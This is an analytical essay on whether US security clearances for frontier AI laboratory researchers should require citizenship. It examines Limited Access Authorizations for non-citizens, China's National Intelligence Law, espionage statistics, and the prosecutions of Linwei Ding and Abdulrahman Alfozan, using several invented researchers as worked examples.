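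Of the four invented researchers, the woman born in Wuhan passes. Officials may not refuse her because of her birthplace, but they may still consider her parents in China when they assess foreign influence. The American who spent nine years in Zurich and London also passes. The Canadian and the Chinese woman on the O-1 visa both fail, and at this stage it doesn't matter that Canada is a close ally and China is a rival. Their nationalities would affect only what they could see under a Limited Access Authorization.

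Section 3.1(c) bars discrimination, but under section 7.2(e) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an adjudicator rejected the researcher from Wuhan because of her birthplace, she could use the appeals process, but a lawsuit would have to rely on the Constitution or another law. A president could also delete section 3.1(c) as easily as the citizenship clause.

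The Constitution would give naturalized citizens more protection than it gives non-citizens. In *Schneider v. Rusk* (1964), the Supreme Court held that naturalized and native-born citizens have the same rights, except that only the native-born can become president. An order that openly barred naturalized citizens from clearances would conflict with that principle, and the government would probably need a much stronger justification for it than for the existing rule against non-citizens.

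## Whether citizenship is a good test of trustworthiness

The case for limiting clearances to citizens rests on four claims: citizens owe the United States allegiance, the government can investigate and punish them more easily, other states have less power to compel them, and a clear rule takes less work than judging each foreigner individually. The argument can hold even if some citizens are disloyal, as long as citizenship makes a person enough more likely to be trustworthy to justify losing the people the rule excludes. Whether it does depends partly on who those people are.

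### Allegiance

New citizens swear to give up allegiance to any other state and to defend the Constitution. Someone who has publicly made that commitment has arguably shown more attachment to the United States than someone who has kept a foreign passport.

But most Americans never made that choice, because they became citizens at birth. The Supreme Court held in *Carlisle v. United States* (1873) that resident foreigners also owe the country a "local and temporary" allegiance and can commit treason. An oath doesn't reliably prevent betrayal either. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic-bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, had sworn allegiance to Britain.

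Defenders of the rule can reply that a resident's allegiance ends when he leaves for good, while a citizen's continues abroad. That is a real difference in legal duty, but it's unclear how much it affects behaviour. Treating a lack of citizenship as a lack of commitment is also risky. The Canadian may have put off naturalizing for any number of reasons. The Chinese researcher on the O-1 visa can't apply until she has held a green card for several years, so in her case the test mostly measures how far she has got through the immigration system.

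### Investigation and punishment

Investigators can check American schools, employers, courts and banks fairly easily. They have much less access to records in China, and asking the Chinese government for help could alert it to the applicant. A foreigner who steals secrets may also be able to avoid prosecution by returning home. China and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty with the United States, and many countries refuse to hand over their own citizens.

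An earlier case at Twitter illustrates the concern about flight. According to Courthouse News' *Man Accused of Helping Saudi Arabia Spy on Twitter Critics*, prosecutors accused two employees of using their access to collect information on Saudi dissidents. Ahmad Abouammo was a dual US and Lebanese citizen, and Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen. After Twitter managers confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, he left for Saudi Arabia and, prosecutors allege, went to work for its government. Abouammo stayed in the United States, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Alzabarah was harder to punish because he had left for his home country, but Abouammo took part despite being a US citizen.

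For this part of the argument, where people have lived and where they could flee matter more than their citizenship. The Canadian's last ten years are easier to investigate than those of the American who lived in Zurich and London, and Canada extradites its citizens to the United States. American citizens can flee too. Edward Snowden went to Hong Kong and then Russia after copying secret documents from the National Security Agency. US laws against espionage and trade-secret theft also apply to non-citizens, who risk deportation as well if convicted.

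The government could test residence directly instead of using citizenship as a proxy for it. Citizenship is arguably a reasonable proxy, since most citizens have spent their lives in the country and naturalized citizens have usually lived there for years. But a requirement of ten years' residence in the United States would be about as easy to check as a passport and would address the investigative problem more closely.

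### Compulsion by another state

The most serious argument is that some researchers' home governments might force them to help, even if they are neither disloyal nor greedy. A government could threaten to punish an honest scientist's parents unless she hands over model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

US officials usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for necessary help, and Article 10 allows the agencies to work both inside and outside China. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work can be detained for up to 15 days under Article 28, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

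Officials infer that Beijing can make any Chinese citizen help with intelligence gathering, wherever that person lives. Article 7 has no exception for citizens abroad, and the duty of secrecy would discourage a researcher from warning her employer. A refusal would also be hard to defend in court, because the Communist Party controls the courts. The Pentagon has used this inference in arguing about AI companies' foreign staff. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security policy, gave it some support in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), arguing that the law went beyond earlier, more defensive security laws and created duties to assist intelligence gathering.

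The law's text does not fully support this inference. Article 7 does not specify what help a citizen must give or set a penalty for failing to give it. Article 28 penalizes obstruction, but it's debatable whether a quiet refusal would count. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. The law contains no clear procedure for enforcing a demand against an engineer in California. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, relied on a narrow reading when they told US regulators in 2018 that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant spying tools in its equipment.

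Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, rejected that reassurance in 2019, arguing mainly that the limits written into Chinese statutes do little to restrain the state when it considers its interests important. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) that foreign commentators have exaggerated the statute, but also that Chinese authorities could put pressure on people without it.

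So the wording of Article 7 matters less than what the Chinese government can threaten, and much of that has little to do with citizenship. China does not recognize dual nationality, and under its nationality law a citizen who settles abroad and naturalizes there automatically loses Chinese nationality. Formally, the researcher born in Wuhan stopped owing any duty under Article 7 when she became a US citizen. But her parents still owe that duty and live under Chinese jurisdiction, where officials could question them, stop them from travelling or threaten their pensions.

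There is evidence that China punishes the relatives of US citizens. In September 2018 Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist and naturalized American, spoke in Washington about mass detention in Xinjiang. Within days, Chinese authorities detained her sister, a retired doctor. Abbas regards this as retaliation, while Beijing says her sister committed terrorism offences. If Abbas is right, the detention was meant to silence a critic. The same method could be used to pressure someone into stealing technology, though that person would have to do far more than stay silent.

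Citizenship does give a government some extra power over a researcher. China could refuse to renew the O-1 researcher's passport, which would make it hard for her to travel and could complicate her visa. It could also make returning home frightening or impossible for her. The naturalized researcher has an American passport and a permanent right to live in the United States, so if China pressured her, she would find it easier to refuse its demands. This supports treating Chinese citizenship as a risk, but it does little to support excluding the Canadian unless there is some reason to think the Canadian government would coerce him into stealing from an American laboratory.

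When an applicant is a citizen, adjudicators already assess pressure on relatives case by case. If they can judge whether the Wuhan-born researcher's parents make her too vulnerable, they could presumably do the same for the O-1 researcher. They might refuse applicants like her more often, and with good reason, but at present they can't consider her at all.

### The cost of judging each case

A citizenship check takes minutes, and officials rarely disagree about the result. Judging foreigners individually would require trained investigators, who already struggle with their caseload and would make mistakes. A single mistake could be disastrous if the person had access to nuclear designs or the weights of a frontier model. A blanket rule also spares the government from telling one ally that its citizens are less trustworthy than another's.

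This reasoning is persuasive when there are plenty of qualified citizens. If the Army needs a thousand truck drivers, it loses little by excluding non-citizens. The reasoning is less persuasive for a frontier laboratory, where the non-citizen may be one of the few people who understand how a model was trained. Excluding that person would save the government the cost of one investigation but might delay the project by months.

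The rule also saves less work than it seems to, because every citizen who applies still goes through a full investigation. Other rules could be just as clear. For example, the government could make permanent residents from a short list of allies eligible after ten years in the country. The list would cause diplomatic arguments, but officials could apply it as mechanically as the present rule. The need for a clear rule is therefore only a weak reason to choose citizenship as the test.

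### The espionage record

Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) is the standard study of Americans who spied. She wrote it for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. Herbig used public sources to build a database of 209 people, and compared those whose espionage began from 1947 to 1979, in the 1980s, and from 1990 to 2015. She defined espionage broadly, to include leakers, unregistered foreign agents, violators of export controls and economic spies as well as people who passed secrets to foreign governments.

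Citizenship did not stop these people. The history also gives limited support to the defenders' argument about coercion, which is a much less common motive than money, divided loyalties or resentment. Foreign ties do seem to matter, however. In her previous edition, which was published in 2008 and covered 173 people, Herbig found that about a third of those who began spying after 1990 were naturalized citizens, a larger share than in earlier decades, and that divided loyalty had become a more common motive.

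The database contains only people whom the government identified and whose cases became public, so it omits spies who were never detected and those whom agencies quietly dismissed to avoid a trial. Most importantly, it covers only Americans. It can help compare naturalized and native-born spies, but it cannot show whether non-citizens would have done better or worse with the same access.

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration, included both groups in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021). He identified 1,485 people who spied on the US government or American organizations from 1990 through 2019.

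| Birthplace | Spies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 890 | 59.9% |
| United States | 583 | 39.3% |
| Unknown | 12 | 0.8% |

Immigrants made up only about 8 to 14 percent of US residents during those years, so they were heavily over-represented among the spies. This is the best statistical evidence for being more cautious about foreign-born researchers, and it is more striking because Nowrasteh favours immigration. But he sorted the spies by birthplace, so his foreign-born group includes naturalized citizens. His definition of espionage is also very broad. Mexico is among the most common countries of birth, which suggests that many of the cases involve smuggling and illegal exports.

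No later dataset seems to repeat either design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000 in a survey it updated in 2023. Where it could identify who was responsible, 49 percent of the cases directly involved Chinese officials or soldiers, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and 10 percent involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom China had recruited. Many of the cases were hacking, which no clearance rule would prevent. A list of Chinese operations will also contain mostly Chinese people, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a Chinese employee is to steal.

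Recent cases follow no simple pattern. In 2025 a judge sentenced Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst from Texas, to seven years in prison for selling military documents to a contact in Asia. The same year, a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a sailor born in China, of spying for China. A Chinese intelligence officer had approached Wei while he was applying for US citizenship, and Wei kept sending information after he became a citizen.

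### Why the two groups cannot be compared directly

An ideal test of the citizenship rule would give the same secrets to citizens and non-citizens who had passed the same investigation, then compare how many in each group betrayed them. The rule makes this comparison impossible because the government has given very few non-citizens the kind of access that millions of citizens with clearances have had. Nearly all the people who betrayed classified US information were therefore bound to be citizens, so their citizenship is not evidence of how trustworthy non-citizens are.

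Measuring spying rates against the whole population creates the opposite problem, because most people never have access to anything worth stealing, and immigrants are unusually common in the technical jobs that provide it. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 650 of them foreign-born, suffers 20 thefts, and foreign-born researchers commit 13. They make up 65 percent of the staff and commit 65 percent of the thefts, so they are exactly as likely to steal as their colleagues. But someone who compared their share of the thefts with the immigrant share of the US population, about 14 percent, would conclude that they were over-represented more than fourfold.

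Investigators' choices can distort the figures too. If the FBI looks harder at Chinese scientists, it will find more of their crimes and bring more mistaken cases against them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the defendants in the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then. Some unknown share of the imbalance presumably reflects whom China recruits.

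Even a large difference in risk might prevent few thefts, because espionage is rare. If a laboratory replaces *N* non-citizens with equally skilled citizens, then

expected spies avoided = *N* × (non-citizens' rate − citizens' rate)

Suppose one citizen in 10,000 and one non-citizen in 1,000 would spy during a decade (both rates are invented). Replacing the 325 non-citizens in the middle case with citizens would avoid about 0.3 spies per decade, or one every 34 years, even though non-citizens are assumed to be ten times as likely to spy. If the non-citizens' rate were one in 100, replacing them would avoid about three spies per decade.

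Whether it is worth excluding 325 researchers to keep out 0.3 spies depends on the damage a spy could do. The exchange looks terrible for protecting ordinary commercial secrets, but it might be reasonable for protecting the weights of a model that could help design biological weapons. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can find 325 equally good citizens, which it very likely cannot. The average for all non-citizens may also be misleading, since the rate of spying could be much higher among Chinese citizens with close family in China than among Canadians.

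### Linwei Ding

People in this debate usually cite two prosecutions of AI company employees. Linwei Ding is a Chinese citizen who came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

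While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company. He did not tell Google about either. Late that year he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai. In his application, which prosecutors quoted, he said he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level" (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026).

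In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence was too weak for a rational jury to find that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the Shanghai program after that period.

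The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, more than the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without the proof that a criminal court requires, so the sanctions did not reinstate the espionage finding.

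A citizens-only rule would have kept Ding away from Google's designs if it had covered them. But the published evidence points to ambition and money as his motives, and none of it suggests that Beijing forced him. His ties to China gave him a market for the secrets and investors who wanted them. An American-born engineer could also have sold them in China, though he would probably have found it harder to make the contacts.

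### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested on 9 October 2026, is a Saudi citizen. He has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to the complaint as reported in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

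According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, in meetings that Alfozan, the man arrested, had no authority to attend. Prosecutors later said they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

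Prosecutors also allege that he communicated in August and September with officials at the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, and searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with the ministry, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. His lawyers say he was only an overly curious tinkerer. Prosecutors also say that the Saudi government paid for his wife and son's one-way tickets home, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence replies that the military contact is a relative by marriage and that his wife left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

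Prosecutors have cited these contacts to argue that he might flee, but they have not charged him with spying for Saudi Arabia. In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse, who had ordered Alfozan held in October, agreed at that hearing to release him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his Saudi ties, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.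 His trial was due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay.

Commentators have already overstated both cases. In an article about an advocacy group's warnings over foreign nationals at AI companies, Mint cited Alfozan's arrest and described Ding as convicted of stealing secrets "to benefit China", without mentioning that a judge had overturned the espionage counts. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was more careful. According to Asianet Newsable, he cited the OpenAI case while warning about commercial and state espionage but did not call it state-sponsored.

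Both men were permanent residents, so a citizens-only rule would have excluded them, but a ban on "foreign persons", as export-control law defines the term, would not have. However, permanent residents can generally apply for citizenship after five years, and Alfozan had probably reached that point before the alleged bugging. If he had become a citizen, he would have met the requirement with the same relatives, contacts in Riyadh and job.

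## Limited Access Authorizations for non-citizens

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) allows a non-citizen to access classified information up to the Secret level for a single project, and it expires when that work ends. LAAs predate the 1995 executive order on clearances. DoD (1987), a personnel-security regulation, defined an LAA as access to Confidential or Secret information after a background investigation covering ten years.

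An LAA is limited to a specific scope as well as to the Secret level. A citizen with Secret eligibility can join another Secret project as soon as the work requires it, but an LAA holder cannot. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that an LAA "is not a national security eligibility" and that any access outside its scope counts as a compromise of classified information. If the Canadian had an LAA for one Secret evaluation and a colleague showed him the results of another, the laboratory would have to report a security incident.

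### The conditions

Section 2.6 of Executive Order 12968 sets the conditions for all agencies. Section 117.10(k) of the contractor rulebook adds stricter ones for companies.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires an agency to have "compelling reasons in furtherance of an agency mission" for granting access, so the access must benefit the government. A laboratory could not justify it by arguing that its next commercial model would be late without a Canadian researcher. Even when the reasons are compelling, the agency may refuse, because the order leaves the decision to its discretion.

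The order also requires "special expertise". The Code of Federal Regulations is stricter, requiring "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that are urgently needed for a particular government contract. An excellent machine-learning engineer probably wouldn't meet this standard, since the laboratory employs hundreds of them, but someone who designed the part of the model that the government wants to test might.

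Contractors must also meet a condition that is not in the order: "a cleared or clearable U.S. citizen is not readily available". This is demanding because "clearable" includes citizens who have no clearance but could probably get one. The invented team's laboratory would have to explain why neither the researcher born in Wuhan nor the American back from Europe could do the job. It could argue that both might take a long time to clear, but the agency could then ask about the other citizens on the staff.

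The access must be for something specific, so a general expectation of future classified work would not qualify. The order allows it for particular programs, projects, contracts, licences, certificates or grants, while the contractor rule refers to a specific government contract and "specified classified information". The rulebook's definition of a classified contract is broad enough to include an agreement or a grant, so a formal agreement to let the government test a model might qualify.

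Finally, the order permits access only if investigators can "appropriately" examine the previous ten years of the person's life. It does not require the person to have spent those years in the United States. Checking years spent abroad is a separate problem that also affects citizens.

### What an LAA cannot cover

The contractor rule lists nine kinds of information that a person cannot access under an LAA. The table combines some of them.

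| Excluded information | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Top Secret information | Everything at the highest classification level |
| Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data | Secrets about nuclear weapons, including their military use |
| Communications security information | Measures that protect government communications, such as encryption |
| Intelligence information | All of it, whatever its level |
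| NATO information | Citizens of NATO countries can get access by another route |
| Information not approved for release to the holder's country | Anything on which no authorized official has decided in favour of release |
| Information with restrictions on foreign disclosure | Anything for which the government has prohibited disclosure in whole or in part |
| Information from another government | Classified material, and anything supplied in confidence |

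Two of these rows have exceptions. DCSA says an LAA holder may see another government's classified information if that government consents in writing. For NATO information, the holder's own country can send DCSA a NATO security clearance certificate for him, which covers one specific NATO contract. The Canadian could use this route, but it would not give him access to US classified information.

The exclusions for intelligence and communications security matter a great deal for AI work. A classified test of a model's hacking ability would probably draw on what American intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers' tools, and the Canadian could not see any of that, even at the Confidential level. He also could not handle the encryption keys that connect a classified computer to a government network. The exclusions might cover half the job of an engineer who adapts models for such networks.

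The ban on Top Secret access comes from the regulation. Section 2.6 of the order sets no fixed ceiling and only limits holders to the level of information that the United States could release to their country. The Defense Department, with the agreement of other agencies, could therefore allow Top Secret LAAs for citizens of some allied countries without a new executive order.

### The releasability limit

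The holder of a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) may see only information that the United States would release to the government of their country of citizenship. The rule seems to be designed for the worst case, in which a holder passes everything they see to that government. A Canadian who did this would give Canada only information that American officials had already decided it could have.

This limit protects well against a holder who works for their own government, but less well against one who sells secrets to someone else. It also takes no account of character. A careless Canadian faces the same limit as a careful one, and a Chinese citizen who informs for Beijing faces the same limit as one who fled the Chinese government.

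The contractor rule excludes information that "has not been determined releasable", so an LAA holder cannot see a document until an official has decided it can be released. This is manageable for an established weapon system, because officials have had years to sort its documents, but an evaluation of a new AI model produces new information. Unless that information falls within a category that officials have already approved, someone has to make a new decision before the Canadian can read it, so he might have to wait for permission to read the test results for a model he trained.

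The limit on what a non-citizen can see depends on current citizenship rather than birthplace. A researcher born in China who had become a Canadian citizen, and was no longer a Chinese one, would come under the limit for Canada, although adjudicators could still consider her relatives in China. Holding more than one citizenship can reduce access. STIG Viewer's *Foreign National System Access* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department security checklist dated June 2026, requires inspectors to confirm that the information is releasable to the person's "country or countries of citizenship". If the Canadian researcher were also a citizen of Iran, she would probably be given no access.

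### The Canadian and the Chinese researcher

The Canadian has a realistic chance of an LAA for the right project. Investigators can check his last ten years without leaving the United States. If he designed the training method that made the new model good at finding software flaws, and the government has contracted for a Secret test of the extent of that ability, the laboratory could truthfully say that no citizen understands the method as well. An official would still need to approve the test material for release to Canada, because the close alliance between the two countries does not itself authorize the release of particular documents. If the material came from an intelligence agency or was Top Secret, an LAA would not give him access to it.

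Having a green card does not affect a researcher's eligibility for a Limited Access Authorization. The same rules cover immigrants and other foreign nationals, so a researcher on an O-1 visa would be in the same position as a green card holder, provided investigators could check the previous ten years of the researcher's life.

The Chinese researcher has been in the United States for seven years, so to cover the required ten, investigators would have to examine about three years of her life elsewhere, presumably in China. Under the defence checklist, she must pass a polygraph test if the investigation leaves gaps. If political, geographic or medical reasons prevent the full investigation or the polygraph, a senior Pentagon official for intelligence and security must approve the LAA. After three more years in the country, she could avoid most of this problem, because she would have spent nearly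 all of the ten-year period there.

The releasability limit would apply for as long as she was a Chinese citizen. Before giving her an ordinary LAA, American officials would have to decide that they could release the same classified information about a frontier model to the Chinese government. They will almost certainly not do so, whatever her skills, record or attitude towards Beijing.

Section 2.6(b) of the order allows the head of an agency, or the senior official in charge of its personnel security, to waive "these requirements" to "further substantial national security interests". The wording appears to cover both the releasability limit and the ten-year rule, so on paper the government can give a Chinese citizen access to information that it would not release to China.

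The contractor rule has no matching exception, because an LAA under that rule is "not valid" for unreleasable information. An agency that wanted to use the Chinese researcher would probably have to engage her directly, outside the contractor program, perhaps as a consultant. One official would have to approve this personally and would take the blame if she turned out to be a spy. An official might do so for a scientist with unique knowledge of an immediate threat, but seems unlikely to for a member of an evaluation team whose colleagues could do most of her work, though perhaps not as well.

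### Getting and keeping an authorization

The process starts with the government's need for a particular person. *Procedural Points #5*, a guide from the law firm Tully Legal, says that an agency official often suggests an LAA to the head of the company. A laboratory that wants to keep a non-citizen researcher on its team therefore needs a government customer who also wants that researcher.

Before applying for an LAA, the company must obtain either a disclosure official's written decision that the information can be released or an export licence approved by the State Department. The LAA does not replace either one.

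For years the central document was a letter of justification from the government agency. According to *Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, an official page archived in 2012, the agency had to identify the person and the contract, describe the person's unusual expertise, and state that the company could not hire a qualified citizen in time. It also had to list the classified material "as precisely as possible" and confirm that the material was releasable. The letter was still in use in December 2020, when *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities* limited the LAA holder's access to the contract named in the letter.

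DCSA now requires a standard form, DD Form 3134, in place of the letter. The program executive officer or equivalent official responsible for the contract must endorse it. The company sends the form to DCSA with proof of the applicant's foreign citizenship, the disclosure decision or export licence, and any clearance certificate from the applicant's own country. It must also supply an approved technology control plan for keeping the applicant away from controlled information that the LAA does not cover.

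The company's security officer starts the background investigation only after DCSA approves this application. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, as citizens do. Investigators then carry out a Tier 5 investigation, the kind they use for Top Secret clearances, although the applicant can never get access above the Secret level. An applicant who has lived abroad within the last ten years may have to complete extra forms for the countries they lived in.

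According to Tully Legal, security officials also interview the applicant about foreign contacts, relatives, ties to foreign governments and how far he exercises his foreign citizenship. They may assess the counterintelligence risk before and after the investigation. A senior official, such as DCSA's director, makes the final decision.

An LAA holder works under closer control than a cleared colleague. Under another copy of the defence checklist, from STIG Viewer (2025), inspectors must make sure that holders cannot enter safes, vaults or secure rooms unsupervised. A cleared US citizen must keep the classified material under continuous control, and the computer system must show the holder only the information his authorization covers. According to Tully Legal, an LAA gives no access to classified information outside the United States, so the Canadian could work on the evaluation in San Francisco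 but not during a month at the laboratory's London office.

The firm also says that the employer must justify the LAA again at least once a year. In the meantime, the employer must tell DCSA about any change of contract or citizenship and any adverse information. DCSA cancels the LAA when the program or project ends. If the Canadian then moves to a new classified contract, the laboratory has to justify an LAA for him again.

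A person's options after a refusal are less clear. Tully Legal describes the deciding official's disapproval as final and says that a holder cannot appeal if the government revokes the LAA on eligibility grounds. Contractors' staff may have more recourse, because their cases appear to go through the Defense Department's usual appeals process under its personnel-security manual, which the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still applying in January 2026.

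A non-citizen who only needs to enter a restricted area, without seeing anything classified, does not need an LAA. The company asks the contracting agency to approve area access instead. This could matter if a laboratory put a classified project in a building where the Canadian does unclassified research.

### Numbers and processing times

No official count of LAAs in force appears to be public. The contractor rule allows them only in "rare circumstances", which could mean dozens or thousands. DCSA could presumably produce a figure for industry, because contractors' applications go to one office. Without public figures, people outside the government can't tell how many holders work on AI, how many come from each country, or how often officials refuse applications.

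DCSA does not appear to publish processing times for LAAs. The closest comparison is an ordinary Top Secret clearance, which requires the same investigation. ClearanceJobs reports that an initial Top Secret case for a contractor takes 243 days, with 20 days to start it, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. An initial Secret case takes 197 days.

Official figures look better. *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a government progress report, reports that DCSA completed its Top Secret-level investigations in an average of 57 days by the end of March 2026, the fastest pace in over a decade. But this average covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest tenth of cases, which is likely to include an applicant who has spent years abroad. The data may also be poor. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the clearance figures that agencies report and found more than 60 percent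 of them unreliable.

An LAA probably takes longer than 243 days in total, because the company first needs the disclosure decision, the agency's endorsement and DCSA's approval of the application, none of which an ordinary clearance requires.

The laboratory must show that it urgently needs the Canadian for the contract, but a citizen could probably get a Secret clearance sooner and might start even earlier on temporary eligibility, which non-citizens cannot get. A shortage of time is therefore a poor reason to request an LAA. The laboratory's argument is strong only if no available citizen has the skill.

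### Whether LAAs could serve a frontier laboratory

Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) suit specialists with rare knowledge who will work on one long contract. Some frontier AI work fits that description. For example, an LAA could work well if a Canadian researcher is the only person who understands why a model behaves strangely after a certain kind of training, and the Air Force has a three-year Secret contract that depends on that knowledge.

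The length of the contract is important. Suppose the laboratory applies on the first day and the LAA arrives eight months later, which is about 243 days and therefore optimistic. For a contract that lasts *L* months, where *L* is at least 8,

share of the contract during which he has access = 1 − 8/*L*

A researcher who waited eight months for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) would have access for 78 percent of a three-year contract and 33 percent of a one-year contract. A six-month contract would end before he got access. The wait is even less suited to the government's voluntary pre-release tests, which start no more than 30 days before release. A laboratory that applied when it handed over a model would get the LAA about seven months after the test had finished.

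A laboratory might avoid this problem by defining the work broadly. The order and DCSA's procedure both allow access for a "program", which could perhaps mean two years of evaluating one model after another under a standing agreement. The Canadian could then change tasks every month without a new LAA, as long as he stayed within the program and the approved categories of information. This is the most promising way to adapt LAAs to AI research, but it depends on an agency accepting a broad scope, and the contractor rule's requirement for "specified" information suggests that many would not. Frontier research also tends to move in directions nobody listed in advance. If the team found an unexpected weakness in the model and the government classified it, the Canadian would have to stop until a disclosure official had considered the new material.

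The difficulties grow when several non-citizens need access. A classified team of thirty might include a Canadian, an Indian citizen and a French citizen, all with LAAs. Each may see only what the United States would release to his or her own country. When the whole team meets, people can discuss only what officials have approved for all three countries, and adding another nationality can only narrow that material. The team could hold separate meetings, but the researchers would then have to remember who may hear what, and a mistaken disclosure would count as a compromise.

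LAAs also could not replace clearances across a whole laboratory. In the middle case for a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 325 are non-citizens. For each of them, the company would have to show that the government urgently needs that person's unusual skills and that none of the 675 citizens could readily provide them. It might manage this for ten people, but if it applied for a hundred, officials would have good reason to doubt that the skills were unusual.

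The current rules allow no LAA for Top Secret work. In a mixed evaluation, a team could try assigning the Canadian to the Secret parts, such as building the software that runs the tests, while citizens handled the Top Secret results. He could not then learn whether his software had worked, or what the model had done with it, unless officials produced a Secret version of the findings that they could release to Canada. Officials could also raise the classification to Top Secret as the findings accumulated. He would then lose access, probably when the results had become interesting enough for the team to need his help.

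## Investigating an applicant who has lived abroad

A clearance investigation mainly checks how an applicant has lived in recent years, and it works best when the applicant spent those years in the United States. The hypothetical American who lived in Zurich and London has been a citizen since birth, but investigators have few ways to find out what he did in Europe. The government can deny him a clearance for that reason, even if it finds nothing against him.

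### What investigators check, and how far back

The government is partway through changing its investigative standards. The 2012 standards have five tiers, each with its own checks and number of years to cover, according to ClearanceJobs. The new standards have three tiers, with Confidential and Secret clearances in the Moderate tier and Top Secret and SCI in the High tier, according to Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model*. The FBI became the first agency to use the new standards in April 2026, and the rest are due to follow by the end of September 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Investigators therefore presumably still used the old tiers for most mid-2026 applicants.

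The new standards date from May 2022, but an August 2025 copy of the government's *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* still listed them as "To be posted soon". The 1997 standards, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2025, are probably the best public guide to the periods involved.

| Subject | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Police records | Places where the applicant lived, worked or studied in the last 5 years | Places where the applicant did so for at least six months in the last 10 years |
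| Finances | Credit checks covering 7 years | Credit checks covering 7 years |
| Employment | No routine check | All jobs in the last 7 years, with interviews about the longer ones |
| References | No routine check | Four people who together cover about 7 years |
| Homes | No routine check | Neighbours and records for the last 3 years |
| Education | No routine check | The most recent or most important degree or period of study |

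Other rules have set different periods. A Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) normally required only five years for Top Secret. The choice of period makes little difference to the American, because nine years in Europe fill most of the longest period in the table and all of the others.

Young applicants have fewer years to account for. Under the 1997 standards, investigators need to go back only to the applicant's eighteenth birthday, or two years if that is longer. A 22-year-old who joins a laboratory straight from university might therefore need only four years of coverage, but could have spent most of them abroad if the degree is from a foreign university such as Oxford.

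### The questionnaire

New applicants still fill in Standard Form 86, but the government has started to replace it with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The White House budget office approved the new form in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). DCSA began using it in April 2026 for the updates that cleared people file every five years, and had collected only a few hundred questionnaires by the end of June. The Performance Accountability Council expects the form to cover every kind of vetting by September 2027.

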